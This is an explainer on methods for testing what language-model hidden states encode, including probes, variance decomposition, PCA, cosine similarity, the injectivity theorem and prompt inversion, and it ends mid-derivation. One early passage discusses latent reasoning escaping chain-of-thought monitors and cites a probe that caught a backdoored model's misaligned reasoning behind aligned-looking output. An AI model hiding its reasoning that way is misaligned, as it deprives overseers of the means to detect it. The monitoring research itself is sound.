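# Testing whether hidden states carry input-specific information: probes, similarity measures and projections

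## Hidden states, slots and the three questions a test can ask

A hidden state is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a language model computes at one of its layers for one position in a text. The model computes its output from these vectors, so researchers examine them to learn what information they contain and whether it affects the output. Researchers measure distances and angles between vectors, plot them in two dimensions, train small classifiers on them, and replace one vector with another. These methods test different things. Two groups of vectors can be far apart on a plot and contain the same information, and a classifier can detect a fact in a vector even if that fact has no effect on what the model writes.

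A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model looks up a starting vector for it. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vectors as a shared channel from which every layer reads and to which it adds. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this in two steps:

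h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, which in most language models means only earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The word "bank" has the same starting vector in a sentence about money and in a sentence about a river, but a few layers later the two hidden states differ because attention has mixed in the surrounding words. At the end of the stack, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The original space is the full space of hidden states, with one axis for each number in the vector.

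A slot is an extra position that developers add to the sequence to hold intermediate or compressed information. Some slots are fixed symbols, such as the memory blocks that Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) append to a maths question in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*. Others are latent tokens, whose vectors the model generates and feeds back to itself instead of writing a word. Gist tokens are slots into which a model compresses a longer text.

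A fixed slot token has the same starting vector for every question, so any information about the question in its later hidden states must come through attention or through the slot's position in the sequence. A slot that follows the question sits further along when the question is longer, so its hidden state may vary with question length and little else. Adding slots also does not guarantee that a model will put anything useful in them. Aichberger and Hochreiter warn that without targeted supervision, a model may ignore its memory blocks or treat them as distracting context.

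People want to know what a slot holds partly because slots replace step-by-step reasoning in words, which a person can inspect. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes reasoning in continuous states as a trade of that text for efficiency. A monitor that reads written reasoning then has nothing to read, so the vectors themselves have to be tested. The same work cites an experiment by Ramjee in which a probe on the continuous states of a deliberately backdoored model detected misaligned reasoning even when the output appeared aligned. There is also an engineering reason to test the vectors, which is to find out whether the model needs them. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) begins with this question about latent tokens, since there is little point in interpreting a vector that the model could do without.

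### Difference, decodability and use

The weakest result a test can establish is that the hidden states differ between inputs. The experimenter holds the slot and the layer fixed, changes the input, and compares the vectors. If they vary, the state is input-specific. This rules out the slot being an inert placeholder, but it doesn't show which part of the input caused the variation. A longer question or a different name in the story may be enough to cause it.

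Decodability concerns a stated property, such as whether the answer to a question is even. To test for it, the experimenter collects hidden states from a frozen model, labels them with the property, trains a simple predictor on some of them and scores it on inputs it has not seen. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier, applied to preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Information about a statement's truth is thus available fairly early in the model, so a wrong final answer need not mean that the information was missing.

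Such a score applies only to one property, one kind of predictor and one set of inputs. Failure may mean that the information is absent, or only that the predictor was too simple to extract it. Success is also ambiguous. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that appears to read grammatical category from hidden states but may be reading which word is present, since most words belong mainly to one category. Word identity is then a confound, meaning a property that correlates with the label in the data and lets the classifier succeed for the wrong reason.

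To find out whether the model uses the information, the experimenter has to change the hidden state and watch the output. In activation patching, for instance, the experimenter copies a state from one run into another. Suppose the first input has the property and the second does not. If the output then moves towards what would be expected for an input with the property, the copied state carried information that the model uses. Showing that the property can be decoded is no substitute for this step because, as the short note *Probes and Validity* points out, a model may carry a feature as a side effect, too late to affect behaviour, or in directions that the final output does not depend on.

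*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state equal Z. The model computes a score of 0 for class zero and a score of Z − 2 for class one. The score for class one is either −2 or −1, so the model always chooses class zero. A classifier on the hidden state is always right, but the model is right only half the time. The example also shows that a claim about whether a model "uses" information needs to specify which output is meant. Changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the score for class one by 1 but doesn't change the model's answer, so an experimenter would find an effect by recording scores but not by recording answers.

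Negative results from interventions need similar care. An experimenter may remove information from one hidden state and see no change in the output. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not prove the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path. The removal may also have been incomplete or damaged something else.

If changing a property in a hidden state changes the output accordingly, then the states must differ with that property, and some decoder, though perhaps not a linear one, could recover it. But states can differ without the property of interest being decodable from them, and a property can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it.

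### Splitting a hidden state into parts

With several slots, a further complication arises. There are now two reasons why two hidden states may differ: they come from different inputs, or from different slots. A simple piece of arithmetic separates them. Write h(q,k) for the hidden state of input q at slot k, all at one layer, and suppose that every input has been through every slot. Then

h(q,k) = μ + s(k) + u(q) + r(q,k)

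where

- μ, the mean, is the average of all the states;
- s(k), the slot effect, is the average over inputs at slot k, minus μ;
- u(q), the input effect, is the average over slots for input q, minus μ;
- r(q,k), the interaction, is whatever remains: h(q,k) − μ − s(k) − u(q).

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied this decomposition to ordinary text, with position in the sequence in place of the slot. They liken it to two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), the standard method for separating the effects of two factors. The decomposition requires no modelling assumption because its four terms add up to the hidden state by construction. When the table of inputs and slots is complete, the total variance is also the sum of a slot part, an input part and an interaction part.

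The mean is common to every state, so it cannot distinguish between them. The slot effect is the part of a state that depends on the slot but not on the question, including any trace of the slot's token and position. This effect can be large. On the same web text, Song and Zhong found that the position effect, averaged over layers, was 0.84 times the size of the mean-centred states in GPT-2 and 0.14 times in Llama 2. The input effect is the part that all slots share for one question. The interaction is the part of one slot's state for one question that the other two effects don't account for.

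Subtracting one state from another makes the roles clearer. For two inputs in the same slot,

h(q,k) − h(q′,k) = u(q) − u(q′) + r(q,k) − r(q′,k)

and the mean and the slot effect have gone. For one input in two slots,

h(q,k) − h(q,k′) = s(k) − s(k′) + r(q,k) − r(q,k′)

and the input effect has gone. Suppose now that the interaction is zero. The difference between two slots is then the same vector for every question. A classifier that reads some property from one slot will read it from the other too, after a constant shift, and the second slot adds nothing about the question. Slots that form neat separate clusters on a plot may differ in this trivial way and no other. Only the interaction can show that different slots hold different things about an input.

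A large interaction does not by itself show that the slots hold different facts. A model could store the same answer along one direction in one slot and along another direction in the next, which would also make the interaction large. To tell the cases apart, one has to train a separate classifier for each slot and compare what information each can recover.

The usual summary figure is the interaction's share of the variance, which is the sum of |r(q,k)|² over all inputs and slots divided by the sum of |h(q,k) − μ|². *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) computes a ratio of this form on averaged hidden states, with the task and the current token as the two factors. A small value there confirms that the two effects add.

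An interaction can matter even when it accounts for a small share of the variation. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the same arithmetic to words such as "walk" that can be nouns or verbs. Their two factors were the word and its grammatical class, and the interaction was whatever is particular to "walk" as a verb. Across six pretrained models, the interaction accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in a token's hidden state, compared with 19% to 38% for the word itself. Most of the rest depended on the sentence. They then removed the direction that all nouns and verbs share and, working within one word at a time so that word identity could not help, trained a classifier on what was left. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the classifier distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

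Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled every effect. When the language contained no interaction, networks with a non-linear activation function still developed one. It was tiny, but statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some interaction therefore comes from the architecture itself, so a small interaction in a set of slots is weak evidence of a division of labour between them.

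Finding an interaction in a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as one saying that a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date the model must complete. They varied the three months independently and split the hidden state at the last token into effects of single months, pairs and the full triple. The interaction for each pair was neatly organised by the number of months between its two members. Subtracting the term for the first two months, which define the interval (January and March in the example), sharply reduced accuracy around layers 15 to 17. Subtracting either of the other two pairwise terms barely changed accuracy at any layer, although both had the same kind of structure.

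### PCA, cosine similarity and the linear probe

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original axes with new ones, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Take n hidden states, subtract their mean to get x₁, …, xₙ, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along vⱼ. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows each state at the point (v₁·xᵢ, v₂·xᵢ). Its explained variance is the share of the total variance that the plot keeps:

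(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

PCA uses no labels and ranks directions only by how much the data vary along them, so a plot of the top components leaves out low-variance directions, whatever they encode. The ranking also depends on the scale of each dimension, and transformer hidden states often have a few dimensions with very large means and variances. Houghton and colleagues divided every dimension by its standard deviation to keep these few from dominating the rest.

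Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a,b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two vectors with unrelated, random directions in d dimensions have a cosine near 0, with a spread of about 1/√d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the spread is 1/64, or 0.016, so two random directions would almost never have a cosine as large as 0.1.

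That baseline holds for random directions, but hidden states share a mean. Suppose two states are μ + x and μ + y, where x and y are perpendicular to each other and to μ, and both have length r. Their cosine is |μ|² / (|μ|² + r²). If the mean is three times as long as x and y, the cosine is 0.9, even though the states have only the mean in common. A mean this large is realistic, since Arora and colleagues found that hidden states grow substantially with depth and that most of the growth comes from the mean. A raw cosine close to 1 may reflect little more than the shared mean, so it is worth recomputing it after subtracting the mean or, when comparing inputs within one slot, the slot's average.

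A linear probe is the simple predictor mentioned above in its most common form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to follow what each layer of a network makes available. In the notation of Barez and colleagues the probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the frozen hidden state, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a number, g leaves the result unchanged. For a choice among classes, it is the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probe amounts to a flat boundary through the original space. Unlike PCA, it receives labels, and it can put all its weight on a direction that accounts for a tiny fraction of the variance. People prefer linear probes to more flexible ones because a flexible probe might work out the property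 for itself from raw ingredients in the state.

### Eight states worked through

An invented example that uses all the definitions has two slots, four questions and three-dimensional hidden states. The first coordinate of each hidden state depends on the slot (10 or −10), the second on whether the question is long or short (3 or −3), and the third on whether the correct answer is yes or no (1 or −1).

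| Question | Answer | State in slot 1 | State in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | yes | (10, 3, 1) | (−10, 3, 1) |
| long | no | (10, 3, −1) | (−10, 3, −1) |
| short | yes | (10, −3, 1) | (−10, −3, 1) |
| short | no | (10, −3, −1) | (−10, −3, −1) |

The mean of the eight states is zero, and the variances along the three axes are 100, 9 and 1. The axes are already the principal components. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps 109/110 of the variance, or 99.1%. It does not show the answer, although most readers would take that percentage as a sign that it leaves out nothing of interest. The plot consists of four points, at (±10, ±3), and at each one a "yes" state lies exactly on top of a "no" state.

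Cosine similarity does little better. The two long questions in slot 1 differ only in the answer, and their states are (10, 3, 1) and (10, 3, −1). The dot product is 108 and both squared lengths are 110, so the cosine is 0.98. Subtracting the slot mean (10, 0, 0) leaves (3, 1) and (3, −1) in the other two coordinates, with a cosine of 8/10, or 0.80. The answer now affects the cosine a little more, but question length still has the larger effect. The same question in the two slots has states (10, 3, 1) and (−10, 3, 1), whose cosine is −0.82, as if their contents were nearly opposite.

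A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and no offset returns 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no", so it correctly classifies all eight states across both slots.

This follows from the decomposition, in which the slot effect is (±10, 0, 0) and the input effect is (0, ±3, ±1). Together they reproduce every entry in the table, so the interaction is zero. The two slots are 20 units apart, ten times the distance between a "yes" and a "no", but they hold exactly the same information about the question.

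Now suppose slot 2 loses the answer, so that its third coordinate is always 0, and everything else stays the same. Slot 1 then holds the length and the answer, while slot 2 holds only the length. The interaction is no longer zero, because its third coordinate is now +0.5 or −0.5, and its share of the total variance is 0.25/109.5, or about 0.2%. The PCA plot still shows the same four points in the same places. A probe trained separately on each slot detects the difference, since it scores 100% in slot 1 but, with length balanced across answers, no better than chance in slot 2.

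Neither version of the table shows whether the model uses the answer coordinate. The model's final step could print "yes" when the third coordinate in slot 1 is positive, or it could use only the length. The hidden states would be identical in both cases, and so would every plot, cosine and probe score. Flipping the coordinate from 1 to −1 would change the output only in the first case.

Networks trained on real tasks can look much like this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly non-linear one). It generalised perfectly on both, and its last step classified both in the same linear way. In the layer just before that step, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. The top principal components showed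 clear clusters for the easy feature but no visible influence of the hard one, even though half of the network's output depended on it.

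## Do two different prompts ever produce the same hidden state?

In a standard language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at their last token, even though several parts of the model merge distinct vectors. Normalisation, for example, discards a vector's overall scale, and attention averages over positions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, the model as a whole is injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same last-token hidden state. The theorem also holds for untrained models, so finding that hidden states differ between inputs is little evidence of what a model has learned.

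### The theorem and its proof

Write r(s; θ) for the final-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. The theorem concerns decoder-only models, in which each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length. Suppose that the starting parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training then takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, for all pairs of prompts at once,

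s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof relies on the model being a real-analytic function of its parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do the activation functions in all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Adding, multiplying or composing such functions gives another real-analytic function.

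Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as the parameters vary:

D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the parameters where D is positive rules out the first possibility. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off all the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the information there. The settings at which these two prompts collide therefore have measure zero. Because there are finitely many prompts, the settings at which at least one pair collides also have measure zero, so a random draw has probability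 zero of producing a collision.

Training has zero probability of moving the parameters onto a collision, because they still have a density after every gradient step. One step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and outside a set of measure zero it is locally invertible. It can therefore stretch or bend a small region of parameter space but cannot flatten it to zero volume.

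Someone can build exceptions by hand. If two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other in a prompt doesn't change the hidden states. They could also give two positions the same position vector and tune the other weights to suppress any remaining trace of position.

A less artificial exception arises from how a model encodes position. The proof assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2, but Llama encodes position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. In a model like Llama, a prompt of one word and a prompt that repeats the word would collide for every choice of parameters, because attention would average identical vectors and return the same vector. Llama's tokenizer normally avoids this by putting a start marker before the text. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) gives a version of the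 theorem that allows for such cases. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the parameters are, or almost all parameter settings map different prompts to different hidden states.

### Looking for collisions in real models

To check the theorem on trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, Python code and a mixed corpus called The Pile. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10⁻⁶. The closest pairs were much further apart than that:

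| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The final-layer figures for Llama and Mistral are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives 1.274 for Llama and about 1.14 for Mistral. Both sets of figures are far above the threshold. The closest pairs in these two models were mostly code snippets that differed only in a few newlines at the end.

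The team then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, compared more than 343 billion pairs, and again found no collisions.

On an actual computer, though, some different prompts must produce the same hidden state. A hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, and specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Possible prompts therefore outnumber possible states beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts much longer prompts than that. Nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings, so the searches had little chance of finding two with the same state.

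### Recovering a prompt with SIPIT

If every prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to work backwards from the states to the prompt. SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built for this, needs the model itself and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It proceeds from left to right:

1. Start with an empty prompt.
2. Append a candidate token to the tokens recovered so far, run the model, and compare the new state with the observed state at that position.
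3. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise try another candidate.

This works because a state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Once the earlier tokens are known, only one next token can produce the observed state. The search uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, so it rarely covers much of the vocabulary.

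SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded, but took over an hour. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released code on another 100 prompts and also recovered them all exactly.

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position, which is a serious restriction. With all 20 states and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the search takes at most about a million tests. With only the last state, guess-and-check would have to search about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. The theorem guarantees that only one of them fits, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding it efficiently to future work. SIPIT therefore does not show that anyone can recover a whole prompt from a single hidden state.

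Unlike a probe, SIPIT also never learns what any direction in the hidden state means. It computes hidden states from guessed inputs and checks for a match, which would work equally well on a network with random parameters.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Von Strauss calls the distance between the closest pair of states the margin. If a disturbance moves every state by less than half the margin, no two states can merge. If it moves them by exactly half, the closest pair can meet at their midpoint.

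Quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits, is a disturbance of this kind. If the spacing between allowed values is δ, each of the d numbers in a state moves by at most δ/2, and the whole vector by at most √d·δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible when

δ < margin / √d

To test this, von Strauss ran models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families at their normal precision and rounded the hidden states afterwards. He found no collisions in his samples at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, where the inequality above fails. The rounding was crude because the largest number in a layer set the spacing for all its dimensions, so at 4 bits any number smaller than about a fifteenth of that maximum became zero. Hidden states often have a few dimensions with very large values, so a finer scheme might well have produced fewer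 collisions.

Nikolaou and colleagues also quantised the model's weights and found no collisions, even at 4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between final-layer states rose from 1.274 to 2.281. However, rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its hidden states at finer precision. Rounding the states themselves can make nearby states identical, so experimenters who save hidden states in a compressed format should check that the compression has not removed the differences they are studying.

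### What this means for a memory slot

Nikolaou and colleagues do not discuss memory slots, but their theorem seems to apply to slots with fixed tokens. A question followed by one or more memory tokens is itself a sequence of tokens, and each slot's hidden state is the last-token state of the sequence that ends at that slot. If so, two different questions almost surely give different states in every slot, whether or not the model has learned to use it. The only exception is the slot's starting vector, which is the same for every question.

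In an experiment that comes close to this situation, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", so the passage made no difference to the model's prediction. The last-token states still differed for every pair of passages, by at least 0.046 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 6.227 in the last.

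Training doesn't necessarily increase the separation either. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, he measured the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour. The first percentile of these distances, divided by the average length of a state, stayed at about 0.2, close to its value before training. An experimenter who appends a memory token to 1,000 questions in an untrained network should therefore expect 1,000 different states, possibly well separated. Differences between the memory token's states after training are evidence of learning only if they are larger than in the untrained network or organised by some property of the question.

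Tests on the output need the same caution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities. If different prompts almost surely give different probabilities, a small change in the probabilities after a swap between two slots is also expected. The change is evidence only if it goes in the direction that the swapped information predicts.

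### Containing information and making it accessible

Information theory explains how a state can contain everything about a prompt and still be of little use. Let X be the prompt, R the hidden state and Y some property, such as whether the answer is even. The mutual information

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from knowing R. The data-processing inequality states that no function g can increase it:

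I(g(R); Y) ≤ I(R; Y)

A model computes its hidden state R from the prompt X, so R cannot contain more information about Y than X does. If every prompt has its own hidden state, X can also be computed from R, so the same inequality holds in the other direction and R and X contain equal amounts of information about Y.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues used this argument to question the purpose of probing. They assumed that no two hidden states are identical in BERT, an earlier model in which positions can also attend to later ones. If so, BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure how far a sentence determines its grammar, and would reveal nothing about BERT.

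Real probes are imperfect, and their scores give only a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(R; Y) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average loss in bits)

For this reason Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe available, however complex, although researchers usually prefer simple ones. Their own experiments show how loose the bound can be. They compared how much information about parts of speech probes could extract from BERT's states and from fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word and ignore context. In theory BERT's states cannot contain less of this information than the fastText vectors. In six of the eleven languages, however, the probe on BERT's states did no better or slightly worse, with a deficit of 0.13 bits in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and suggest that research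 should turn to how easily information can be extracted.

A definition suited to this already existed. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans in full but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Their measure depends on a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. For each predictor f in V, let f(Y | R) be the probability it gives to the true value of Y after seeing R. Then

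H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | R) that any f in V achieves

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | R)

where ∅ means that the predictor sees no input and can only use the overall frequency of each value. The result is the usable information. If V contains every possible function, it equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it measures what a linear probe could extract with ideal training.

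Mutual information can exceed the information that a linear classifier can use. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each independently equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property Y is whether they are equal. The state determines Y completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No straight line separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, and the linear classifier with the lowest average loss gives each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If the next layer adds the product a·b as a third number, a linear classifier can read Y from that number, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

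Xu and colleagues point out that computation can create usable information, even though it can't create mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the computation adds no new information about Y and only puts the existing information into a form that the predictor can use.

### When a probe fails

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This is right for the exact state at the last token and for a property that the prompt determines. For example, Słowikowski and Majewski's inversion method, which searches for tokens differently from SIPIT, recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. It recovered 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position instead of 2,000, so most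 of the failures had come from the search.

In other conditions, the information can be missing. A slot placed before the question cannot contain anything about it, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A prompt may also lack the information needed to determine the label, for instance when the label is the writer's age and the text gives no hint of it. Rounding states to 4 bits can make two inputs with different labels indistinguishable. Projecting the states can do the same, as it did with "yes" and "no" in the PCA plot of the eight invented states. Latent tokens are a less certain case. The theorem covers sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a latent token is a vector the model generates, so the proof would have to be extended to cover it.

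Even where different prompts do produce different hidden states, this does not show what the network has computed or what its later layers can use. Suppose a prompt asks for 4,817 × 2,936. The last-token state of an untrained network contains the product, in the sense of mutual information, because it contains the two numbers. But the network has not calculated the product, and a linear probe trained on many such prompts would presumably fail to find it. That failure is informative because a model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract, and cannot use everything an unlimited decoder could. If the same kind of probe succeeds on new multiplications after the network is trained, then training has made the product accessible without changing the mutual information.

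## Memory blocks in a maths model, seen through PCA

Aichberger and Hochreiter replace a maths model's written reasoning with memory blocks. Their method, Reasoning in Memory, appends the same blocks to every question, and the model then writes only the final answer. They conclude, mainly from PCA plots, that training makes the blocks' hidden states depend on the question. But the hidden states of fixed blocks vary with the question even in an untrained network, so the relevant comparison is how much they vary before and after training. A PCA plot can show only part of that variation.

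Each block consists of two memory tokens between two markers, so the eight blocks of the final model add 32 tokens. The model processes them together with the question in a single pass. Training has two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model must predict a written reasoning step after each block. The training set has 386,000 school maths questions with up to 13 steps each, so the model sees up to 13 blocks. A block can attend to the question and to earlier blocks, but not to the written steps.
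2. In the second stage, Aichberger and Hochreiter drop the reasoning steps and train the model to give the final answer after each of eight blocks.

They tested the method on GPT-2 and on two small Llama models, and made the plots for the smaller of these, Llama-3.2-1B.

### The plots

During training, Aichberger and Hochreiter saved the model every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 checkpoints from the first stage and six from the second. At each checkpoint they ran the model on every test question in GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, and recorded each block's hidden state at the penultimate layer. They projected all these states into a shared PCA basis, which explains 25% of the total variance. An appendix repeats the plots for other layers.

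They also plotted the change from the first block to the last, δ(q) = h(q,8) − h(q,1), subtracting the states in the original space before projecting the result. Because PCA is linear, the order of subtraction and projection doesn't affect where the points fall in a given basis, apart from a constant shift. The subtraction removes the input effect, and the slot effects that remain are the same for every question, so any spread between questions in this plot comes from the interaction.

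Before training, the states appear "largely collapsed" in the plots. After training, they form broad clouds, and each block's cloud is in a different location. The average path of each block during training is smooth, but this is weak evidence of organised learning because PCA also produces smooth curves from random walks.

As a check on the plots, Aichberger and Hochreiter took the two questions that were farthest apart and computed the cosine similarity of their states in the original space. For the first-to-last changes, it was 0.09 at layer 12 and 0.01 at layer 16, the last layer.

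A cosine this low means that the interaction is large for at least one of these two questions. Without any interaction, every question would have the same δ and the cosine would be 1. We can write δ(q) = d + e(q), where d is the average change and e(q) is the part particular to the question. If two changes are perpendicular, at least one of them points 45° or more away from d. For that question, e(q) must be at least 0.7 times as long as d, since the sine of 45° is 0.71.

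### What an orthogonal projection can hide

A PCA plot is an orthogonal projection, which means that it drops every component of a vector perpendicular to the plane of the plot. For any two states h and h′, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|h − h′|² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the dropped directions)²

The last term cannot be negative, so two states are never farther apart in the plot than in the original space. Suppose the plot shows the first two of three coordinates and two states differ by (3, 4, 12). They are 5 units apart in the plot and 13 in the original space. If they differed only in the third coordinate, they would appear at the same point in the plot, like the "yes" and "no" states in the earlier example.

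Hidden states that are separated in the plot are also separated in the full space, so the clouds after training reflect real differences between them. The apparent collapse before training is less certain, because the states could have been close together or could have differed in directions the plot leaves out.

The explained variance is the share of the average squared distance between states that a plot keeps. This is because the average squared distance, over all pairs of states that went into the PCA, is twice the total variance in the original space and twice the variance along the two axes in the plot. Here the explained variance is 25%, so the root-mean-square distance in the original space is twice that in the plot.

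That average covers all the states, and the share for the untrained model alone may be much lower. PCA chooses the directions in which the pooled states vary most, and nearly all of those states come from checkpoints saved after training began. Suppose the questions vary only along axis A, with a variance of 9, in each of the 24 saved checkpoints, and only along axis B, with the same variance, in the untrained model. Suppose also that all 25 sets of states have the same mean and number of questions. The pooled variance is then 8.64 along A and 0.36 along B. A plot of the first principal component keeps 96% of the variance but shows the untrained model as a single point, even though its questions are as far apart as those of the trained model.

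The collapse needs a separate check whether or not Llama behaves like this. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, treats its PCA plots as exploratory because the directions of greatest variance may not be the ones that matter for the task. It follows them up with linear probes.

### One pair out of 869,221

Aichberger and Hochreiter's check in the original space concerns the pair of questions that are farthest apart in the plot. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, according to the dataset sizes that Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, list for their own experiments. The number of pairs is

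1,319 × 1,318 / 2 = 869,221

The cosine of the most extreme pair tells us very little about the other 869,220 pairs. Suppose 1,318 questions produced exactly the same first-to-last change, and one question, perhaps an unusually long one, produced a change perpendicular to it. The farthest pair would have a cosine of 0, but 867,903 pairs, or 99.8% of the total, would have a cosine of 1. The trained model's broad clouds make such an extreme case implausible, but they don't show what the typical cosine is.

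The result also depends on the size of the test set, because the largest distance in a sample can only grow as the sample does, whereas the median distance stabilises. Comparing the farthest pair before and after training would be better than reporting a single figure, although it would still depend on one or two unusual questions in each model.

### Comparing the states in the original space

Comparing every pair of test questions takes little computation. Llama-3.2-1B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, so the states of one block at one layer for all test questions contain 2.7 million numbers. An ordinary computer can calculate all 869,221 distances within seconds for both the untrained and the trained model.

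The useful figures are the median distance and a few percentiles. Training may lengthen all the hidden states, which would move the states for different questions further apart even if the angles between them stayed the same. An analysis should therefore also report distances relative to the states' average length, and cosines computed after subtracting the block's mean. During training, Aichberger and Hochreiter tracked average length and the cosine between memory tokens in the same block. That cosine compares two tokens for one question, so it cannot show whether different questions have different states.

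The next step is to split the variance. Let S, U and R be the average squared lengths of the slot effect, the input effect and the interaction. Then, apart from a tiny correction for the finite number of questions,

average squared distance between two questions in the same block = 2(U + R)

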